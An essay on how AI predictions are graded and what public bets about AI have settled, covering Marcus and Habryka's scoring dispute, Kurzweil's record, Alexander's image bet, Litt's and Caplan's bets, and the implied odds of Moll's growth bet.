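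Habryka graded each prediction by writing down its opposite and asking which of the two looked more correct in hindsight. This is a good test for vague claims because the grader has to say what failure would have looked like, but the grader must also decide what the original meant. Habryka's opposite of the second prediction was that there had been a massive advance in 2024. Leaving out GPT-5 settled most of the argument before he had looked at any evidence. His opposite of "modest" adoption was either almost no adoption or one of the fastest in US history. That was generous to Marcus, since anything in between would have counted as modest.

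The number of models left the least room for interpretation. Habryka counted more than 20 from 2024 on Epoch AI's list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, though he admitted that computing power was an imperfect proxy for ability. Marcus conceded that 7–10 was an underestimate, but replied that only about two such models had existed when he wrote and that his forecast had surprised people. A commenter pointed out that people in Habryka's circles had expected dozens since mid-2023, so the range looked low to them, though both groups would have judged a forecast of "7 or more" correct.

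In his review, Marcus had dropped the range and said only that there were "many such models now". He could have argued that he was counting companies, since his last prediction has profits split "7–10 ways". The models Habryka listed came from eleven companies, so the prediction would still have been wrong, but only by one.

The GPT-5 prediction can be read in two ways in good faith. Marcus treated GPT-5 as the test, and said he deserved credit for setting an "explicit specific yardstick" because practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent. Habryka treated "no massive advance" as the test and the bracketed mention of GPT-5 as an illustration. In 2024, OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Habryka considered them the biggest advance since the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

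Commenters were divided. One was surprised to side with Marcus on almost every prediction, and remembered 2024 as a year of growing doubts about language models. Another leaned towards Habryka because, on Marcus's reading, the prediction would have failed if OpenAI had merely named one of its reasoning models GPT-5. A third suggested wording that would have been clearly correct, namely that no model released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through sheer scale.

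Part of this dispute could be checked against old prediction markets. Habryka thought that expecting GPT-5 by the end of 2024 would have been "quite aggressive", but a commenter found that in January 2024 the markets had given it a 76% chance. So Marcus had gone against the crowd, and he deserves some credit for that even if the broader claim failed.

The argument about adoption was partly about what "modest lasting corporate adoption" meant. Habryka took it to mean adoption that was modest and would last. It could also mean that many companies would try AI but only a modest number would stick with it. Marcus meant something like the second, since he replied that many corporations had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption". A commenter cited surveys in which business use of AI was growing by between 38% and 78% a year, but adoption can grow quickly from a small base and still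 be modest. Habryka agreed that the second reading was less clear-cut, and that nobody could tell at the end of a year whether adoption would last, so he seems to have been too confident in giving a score of zero.

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and a product of motivated reasoning. He also accused Habryka of inventing his own definition of profits. One commenter rejected most of Marcus's other complaints but agreed with this one, because Marcus had plainly not meant the companies "selling the shovels", such as Nvidia. Habryka thought a score of 4 would be defensible and 5 would be a stretch.

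### Marcus's lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct but didn't say which one was wrong. His count leaves out the other eight, made with medium or low confidence, including one that AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025. Without them, readers can't see whether he was right more often when he was more confident.

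Nine of Marcus's 17 predictions were that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the US. Three of those nine were that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each continue to affect generative AI, which is close to making one prediction three times. Other predictions went against prominent forecasts. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI that year. He also predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on LessWrong, independently judged that prediction correct.

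Marcus does sometimes admit mistakes. In the post where he gave himself seven out of seven, he also said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had valued OpenAI at over $150 billion, and that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024.

His predictions for 2026 are harder to grade. AGI has not arrived, but that prediction runs to the end of 2027. He expected AI to become an issue in the US midterm elections, and candidates of both parties did campaign on it in November. He also wrote that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on alternatives to language models would "escalate". Neither prediction has a threshold, so he will have a lot of discretion when he grades them. He also predicted that he would do worse in 2026 than in 2025, so if he does, he can count that prediction as correct.

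The boldest prediction was that 2025 would "be known as the year of the peak bubble", although valuations "may go up before they fall". On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and its shares fell about 14% before recovering some of the loss (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*). By 20 November they were down more than 29% since the end of October, despite strong results (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*). In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) concluded that the bubble seemed to have popped, and noted that Oracle had lost around 61% since he declared "peak bubble" in September 2025.

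Oracle fits the prediction well. A fall across the whole sector in late 2026 is harder to judge against it, because Marcus named 2025 as the peak but also allowed for later rises. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He had already declared the bubble over in a post of 26 December 2025, "The AI bubble is all over now, baby blue", which Rubin includes in *AI Reading List*. He also didn't foresee what set off the November fall. He wrote on his blog, *Marcus on AI* (2026), that "none of this was on my bingo card", referring to Huang's troubles.

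### Kurzweil and the volunteers

The dispute over Ray Kurzweil's predictions is older and has more data. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he first counted 108 predictions in it and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions from the 1990s. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, according to the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

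The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a second opinion on the book's predictions. He split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them returned a total of 531 verdicts. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported that 42% of the verdicts were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of verdicts true and 57% false.

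Armstrong's companion post on his method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, sets out the graders' instructions. Some favoured Kurzweil by giving him two extra years, until 2011, and counting a trivial prediction as much as a bold one. Others worked against him. Graders had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and they could not give him the benefit of the doubt. When Kurzweil graded himself, he could go by what he had meant.

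The LessWrong and Reddit volunteers each worked through the statements in a random order, so they couldn't pick the ones they found easiest. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to judge, and they didn't receive the instruction to judge each one separately from its neighbours. Either difference might have contributed to their lower marks.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one prediction, as the totals of 108, 147 and 172 show. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50% if it is graded as two predictions but fails if it is graded as one. Splitting can also hurt the forecaster, who gets four misses for one mistake if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false.

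Other outsiders disagreed even more widely. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a professional futurist called Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound". He had reviewed his own forecasts in a similar way and found 88% of them correct or essentially correct. Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% on the same predictions for which his fans cite 86%.

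Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, which he split into 105 statements. Volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). This was much worse than the result for 2009.

### Outside graders

An outsider has less reason to flatter the forecaster, but still has to choose which claims to grade and how to interpret them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the US and China to build it. Two 2026 evaluations of the essay, both made with a lot of help from Claude, differed on what he got most wrong.

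The first, in March, was about revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. One reader objected that his forecast was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go. The evaluator agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording. Another reader complained that the evaluation neglected rivalry with China, which was central to the essay, and the evaluator added a section about it.

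The second evaluation came out around the essay's two-year mark. It graded three of eight claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The claim it graded wrong was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies' secrets gave the US a lasting lead. By then the best open models were only three to six months behind, but the most advanced models were still proprietary, so Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading. The grader used the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it, and promised to reconsider if the gap grew to more than 18 months for two generations of models. A commenter thought the prediction was a miss, but "not a clear miss".

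Both evaluations covered one essay, so a reader can check what they left out, but this is much harder when the grader collects claims from many sources. Taylor calls her yearly list a "convenience sample" and prefers specific, near-term predictions. She graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. The correct one, by Marcus, said that AI would fall short. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI.

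AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) selects the "loudest" public predictions. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses included Amodei's claim about code and Altman's about agents joining the workforce. These results are useful for judging the people who made the claims, but not for estimating how accurate AI forecasters are in general, because the list leaves out quieter forecasts, including any that came true.

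Their verdicts are open to dispute too. Taylor and the Ledger both marked Amodei's prediction as false, as Redwood Research had before them. But Redwood Research relied largely on the share of lines of code that AI had written, while Taylor said the number of lines was not a relevant measure. She also marked a forecast as simply false although it had given AI only a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025.

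The Ledger's verdict on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has a similar problem. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The Ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number. This is good evidence against Hinton's advice, since there is now a shortage of radiologists. But he forecast how well software would perform, which the number of radiologists employed doesn't measure.

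Graders can also make simple errors. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded in 2012 that experts' predictions about when AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed with her.

Some claims are wrong on almost any reading. Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu allows that someone could argue Meta is still dying, since Zitron gave no date. But the revenue growth contradicts Zitron's argument that large technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

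### Language models as graders

Reading years of someone's posts takes a long time, so people have begun using language models to do it. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to grade 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022, against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. In this analysis, Marcus was more right than wrong overall and did best on specific technical criticisms.

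No human checked the verdicts. The project's creator said in a discussion on frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, that the two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but disagreed on borderline ones. Claude had graded from its own judgement, without a published table of evidence, while ChatGPT had compared broad themes with AI companies' documentation. One commenter asked why a company's blog would confirm criticism of that company. The creator conceded that it was circular for a language model to grade claims about language models, had no good answer to the problem, and invited readers to check any verdict that looked wrong. Another commenter replied that the creator should have done the checking himself.

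In blind checks, DeepSeek V4 and Grok agreed with the Ledger's verdict on Hinton. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models could also have disputed the criteria, because models that apply the same criteria can agree even if those criteria don't fit what Hinton said.

Models can also agree on the facts and still give different grades. *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* (kostaj, 2026) reports a test in which models labelled statements as true, mostly true, misleading or false. When the statement was that all almonds are grown in California, every model called it false except Claude Opus 4.7, which called it misleading. Predictions full of words like "modest" and "lasting" are likely to be harder to grade than these statements about the present. Still, an automated grader can grade a prediction under several readings and report how much the score changes, which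 would take people far longer.

### Bias and wording

Marcus's and Habryka's total scores for Marcus's predictions differ by 3.75 points. The predictions about GPT-5, adoption and profits, which each have two reasonable readings, account for 2.9 points, or about three-quarters of the difference. The prediction about the number of models accounts for another 0.65. Its wording was fairly clear and Marcus conceded that the number was outside his range, so this is the clearest sign that he graded himself leniently. The last 0.2 comes from the prediction about moats.

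The ambiguous wording of the three predictions allowed the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why Marcus chose the reading that favoured him every time and Habryka chose the other. By chance, all three would go Marcus's way one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence of bias. A neutral grader who gave half of the disputed credit would have arrived at a score of 4.7.

With Kurzweil, bias probably explains more. The two groups of volunteers had nothing at stake and received similar instructions, yet the shares of predictions they judged correct differed by 12 points. Kurzweil's lower grade for himself, 86%, was 44 points above the more favourable group's. Counting every statement that group couldn't decide on as correct would raise its grade to only about 54%. Even counting every verdict short of an outright "false" as correct would raise it to about 83% at most, still below Kurzweil's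 own grade. The comparison is rough, because the lists of predictions differ and the volunteers may have confidently read some predictions in ways he would reject.

A commenter on Armstrong's project suggested a way to measure the effect of wording. Some graders would see a prediction such as "technology X will be ubiquitous", and others would see "technology X will not be ubiquitous". None would know who had made the prediction, so their opinion of the forecaster couldn't influence the result. If 60% accepted the first version and 55% accepted the second, the total would be 115%, and the extra 15 points would show that the wording is loose enough for people to agree with whichever version they see. This is Habryka's inversion with a different person judging each side.

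## What have public bets about AI settled?

Both sides of a bet agree to its wording before anyone knows the result, which should prevent disputes like the one between Marcus and Habryka. This has mostly worked in the best-known bets about AI. The bettors have seldom argued for long about who won, but they and their readers have argued much more about what the win proved.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader who goes by Vitor $100 that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes within three years. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it often failed at compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these errors. Vitor thought the errors showed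 that the model had no internal picture of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the post that closed the bet, gives the terms on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available, and the two bettors would use it to generate ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

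Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen wouldn't generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted three of the prompts as successes, including a farmer in a cathedral, whom he identified by his little hat. He thought some leeway was fair because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot.

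Alexander's readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. In another test, 20 raters compared the two models' images without knowing which model had made them, and slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmers to Imagen's. Alexander had marked that prompt as a failure for DALL-E 2 and a success for Imagen. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

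| Prompt | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child in a desert riding a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
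| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

On the final day, GPT-4o got all five scenes right on its first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander then wrote that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence. If Alexander had been the judge, the bet would have ended in 2022 on evidence he now considers weak.

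In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, or a company could have added examples to fix those failures. Marcus found new failures within minutes. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row.

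Alexander had published his own example of a failure, in which GPT-4o couldn't correctly draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He suspected that the model loses track of a long prompt much as a person would after hearing it once, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this. He thinks real understanding is just matching deeper patterns, so humans and AI differ in degree and not in kind. He sees the bet as another case where people said AI would need real understanding to do something, and then AI did it with better pattern-matching.

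Memorisation alone doesn't explain the results well. Marcus also reported that GPT-4o succeeded with a prompt much like those in the bet, which asked for a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. The failures that both men found involved scenes with more parts, or stranger ones. This suggests a real ability that breaks down as scenes become more complicated, which is compatible with both men's accounts. They disagree about whether the breakdown shows that something essential is missing, and five fixed prompts can't settle that.

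The result is stronger evidence against Vitor's view than against Marcus's. Vitor thought the problem might require human-level AI and accepted the five prompts as a fair test of that. Marcus never accepted them as a fair test, and says he did not take part in 2022 because he thought it was a "stupid bet". He offered Alexander a different bet, that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Before betting, they would have to agree on what counts as easy, such as how many attempts someone may make to find a failure.

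### A paper good enough for the *Annals*

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged his own bet and conceded it more than three years early. In March 2025 he mocked exaggerated claims about AI on social media, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, bet him that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's interview with Litt, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

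Besiroglu (2025) gave fuller terms on the platform Manifold, in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI has to do the research without detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides whether a paper meets the *Annals*' 2025 standard.

In the comments, Litt explained that the budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. One paper wouldn't normally be enough, because the bet was about a repeatable ability, but he would accept a single feat as great as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He called the question an "imperfect proxy" for what he and Besiroglu had been discussing, and said it was meant to stand in for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research.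 He wasn't sure how to judge the bet if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. If the situation was unclear, he intended to lean towards Besiroglu.

In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He had gradually shortened his timelines over the previous year, but now thought he had also misjudged existing models. He said the misjudgment had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He was still unsure whether a model could invent a new technique or ask the right question. In April, Manifold's users gave Besiroglu's side a 63% chance of winning.

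On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of AI results that each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Litt conceded within about a week. He told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon.

Litt had been wrong about the pace, since in 2025 he had expected AI to do high-quality research "in the next couple of decades". He explained that the models already knew so much that a human with the same knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he had concluded that they lacked other abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could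 write any of them. He now called that "definitely not true", because the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

The unclear case he had described in 2025 had largely come about, and he leaned towards Besiroglu, as he had said he would. A stricter judge could have waited for an actual paper, or for good papers across all of number theory. His concession settled their disagreement about pace, but by his own account AI still lacked many of the skills mathematicians use.

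Later events make the concession look well judged. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several computer proof checkers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Litt had given a proof of the hypothesis as an example of a single feat that would be enough, but he had specified that it be autonomous. Without the concession, he might have had to decide how much Alpöge contributed and whether the computing cost less than $100,000.

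### Six midterms

The economist Bryan Caplan expects to lose a public bet about AI. In January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), he argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria". Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, challenged him to the bet.

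By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may attempt each exam only once. Caplan will grade them as he grades his students. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. He can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam that was flawed or unfairly graded.

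Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row by the time he accepted Barnett's offer, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Earlier, when his record was 21 wins and no losses, Caplan wrote on Econlib that one bet might be luck but that a consistent run of wins is "almost all signal".

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after Caplan and Barnett agreed the terms. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 on the same midterm, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and gave GPT-4's answers a 66, also an A. On a question about the minimum wage, Caplan gave 17 points out of 20 and Barnett gave 8. They were grading different answers, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but Caplan's stake in the result doesn't seem to have made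 him harsh.

Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post about the exam, much as Marcus later suspected that Alexander's prompts had leaked. Friends assured Caplan that OpenAI hadn't, and he then tried an exam from a completely new course. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. "This is the real deal", Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The terms of Caplan's bet guard against this problem by using the most recent exams at the time of the test, a protection that Alexander's bet lacked.

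Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected AI to earn a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. But he didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Manifold users have since put his chance at 7%. As far as public reports show, he has neither conceded nor paid. The terms don't require him to do either before the formal test, and he has no financial reason to hurry because he already holds Barnett's money.

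Caplan did change his mind about the software, which he called "the exception that proves the rule". A reader of his original post had warned that anyone who always bets against new technology will be right at least 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters. But Caplan remained sceptical about AI more broadly. When he later bet against the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, he still expected AI to be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect, as he explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The two positions are consistent, since an A in economics is little evidence of how quickly AI will change the economy. Caplan and Barnett's other bet, on explosive growth, is closer to that question.

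### A list of milestones

Barnett had himself bet against rapid progress less than a year before he challenged Caplan. In 2022 he and Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet to anyone who expected very capable AI soon. They would win if no more than one of several milestones occurred by 1 January 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of the milestones. One was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Another was a score above 90%, without a calculator, on MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems. A third was a training run for a single model on hardware that would cost $1 billion on the cloud market.

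Scores on MATH soon jumped, and Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50%. He had thought the problems were hard because the dataset's creators and others said so, and because he had seen only examples chosen by bloggers. He then downloaded the problems, read them, and decided they were relatively easy. He therefore treated the result mainly as evidence about the dataset, and made his median date for AGI only a few years earlier.

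Barnett conceded well before the deadline, and he and Besiroglu paid one of the people who had accepted the offer. That person agreed to settle early but kept the option of reversing the decision and the payment if events took an unexpected turn, and committed to spending the money on equipment for AI safety research. In a comment on Manifold, Barnett said he lost because his timelines had been "simply too long" and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

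The bet was also riskier for the pair than it looked. Any two milestones were enough to beat them, so the easiest two decided the result. Someone who finds each milestone unlikely can easily underestimate the chance of losing such a bet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has six milestones with a 20% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least two occur is about 34%. If they all depend on the same progress, and so happen together or not at all, the chance is 20%.

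Winning the bet is weak evidence for the winners' own theory. Anyone who extrapolated from past test scores had good reason to accept the offer, even if they expected human-level AI to take another 50 years. The result showed that Barnett and Besiroglu had underestimated progress on particular tests. Barnett concluded that his timelines were wrong too, but the result alone didn't establish that.

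### Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether AI will become extremely powerful gradually or in a sudden leap. They managed to find one near-term event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which they gave different probabilities.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reports that Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the Olympiad and be able to win gold under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. The original wording covered the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Christiano later clarified that 2023, 2024 and 2025 counted. Yudkowsky's figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, because he had worried that a technicality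 might hide a real success. The question would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Some commenters doubted at first that OpenAI's announcement met the exact conditions, but Christiano confirmed the result and the question resolved yes.

This was a small win for Yudkowsky. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's was exactly 16%, Yudkowsky had considered the event twice as likely, which gives him an advantage of one bit under the log score. A reader who had found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's advantage would have been only 0.92 to 0.84, and the same reader would have moved from 50% to 52% in his favour. Both forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have, with Brier scores of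 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, compared with 0.25.

The result is even weaker evidence on whether AI progresses gradually or in sudden leaps. A Google DeepMind system had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, one point short of gold. Someone who believes in gradual progress can accept that it was faster than expected without giving up that view, and the step from silver to gold was too small to count as a leap. To test these views against each other, the two men would have needed to bet on an event that one considered likely and the other very unlikely.

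### A market crash

The investor Marcus Abramovitch and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen have bet on whether the AI market will crash, and their deadline is close. The falls of autumn 2026 show how much such a bet depends on its definition of a crash. Nvidia's fall of more than 29% and Oracle's of about 61% would both meet a 25% threshold, but only Oracle's would meet a 50% threshold, and using an index of many AI companies could change the result. The result can also depend on whether the bet uses the lowest price or the price on the last day.

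Even if everyone agreed that a crash had happened, its cause could remain unclear. Nvidia's shares fell sharply after its chief executive resigned, so some of the loss may reflect doubts about his successor rather than about AI. Share prices can also collapse while a technology continues to spread, as the internet did after 2000. Someone could expect a crash because they think AI doesn't work, or because they think it works but investors have overpaid for it.

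### Why the theory usually survives

A theory usually predicts an event only in combination with other assumptions, so the loser of a bet can give up one of those instead of the theory. Barnett first gave up his belief that MATH was hard. Litt gave up the assumption that AI would need human skills to do research at the highest level. Such a revision may well be correct, as Barnett's seems to have been, but it is more convincing if the bettor raised the problem before the result. Litt had warned in 2025 that AI might be excellent at only some parts of number theory. Marcus had told Alexander in June 2022 that success with particular prompts wouldn't show a general ability, so he didn't invent his objection as an excuse after the event. Barnett read the MATH problems only after AI had started to solve them.

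A bet settles more when people disagree about when something will happen. Litt thought high-quality AI mathematics was decades away and Besiroglu thought it would come sooner, so the event they bet on was close to what they disagreed about. Alexander and Marcus disagree about what understanding is, and they could agree about every picture GPT-4o drew and still disagree about that.

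## What do the odds of a bet reveal about belief?

Long before anyone wins a bet, its stakes give readers a number. Suppose one person stakes $1 that an event will happen and another stakes $4 that it won't. The first gains $4 with probability p and loses $1 with probability 1 − p, so they break even when 4p = 1 − p, or p = 20%. In general, if the person backing the event stakes A and the opponent stakes B, the break-even point is

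p = A/(A + B).

The implied probability of a bet is the chance of the event at which both sides would expect to break even. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should back the event if they think it is more likely than that, and bet against it if they think it is less likely. The implied probability therefore lies between the two bettors' beliefs, and neither of them has to hold it.

### A bet on explosive growth

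In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI would soon transform the US economy. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026), the fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this against $40,000 from Moll, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000, and these 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% probability that the fast-growth side wins.

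Moll's own estimate seems to be far lower. Less than a month later, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, called growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years. The bet has a higher threshold and a closer deadline, so Moll should think a loss even less likely. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but doubt that automation will spread through the whole economy fast enough for double-digit growth. They consider 4–5% growth a much more reasonable baseline, and think even that would be massive.

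Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moll gives fast growth a 2% chance and MacAskill gives it 40%. Moll then expects to gain $9,000 and MacAskill expects to gain $10,000. Both would also have accepted these odds if their estimates had been 15% and 25%, so a reader who knew only the odds couldn't tell whether they disagreed a lot or a little.

The threshold matters as much as the odds. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Someone who expected 12% would be predicting the fastest growth in living memory, but could still sensibly bet on Moll's side.

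Several clauses determine what the 20% refers to. Growth counts only if it takes GDP per person 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16% in a year but would be only 2% above its previous peak. Under another clause, only humans count as people. Without it, if official statistics began to include AI systems in the population, output per person would drop, and the fast-growth side could lose even while the economy was growing explosively. Moll posted the clause about recessions and MacAskill posted the one about humans, so each closed a loophole that could have made his own side lose.

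The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the GDP figures and later revises them. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, but if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. Revisions after that don't reopen the bet, so a correction in 2036 can't force someone to return money they won in 2030. If the result is still in dispute, a neutral arbiter will decide, though the bettors haven't chosen one yet.

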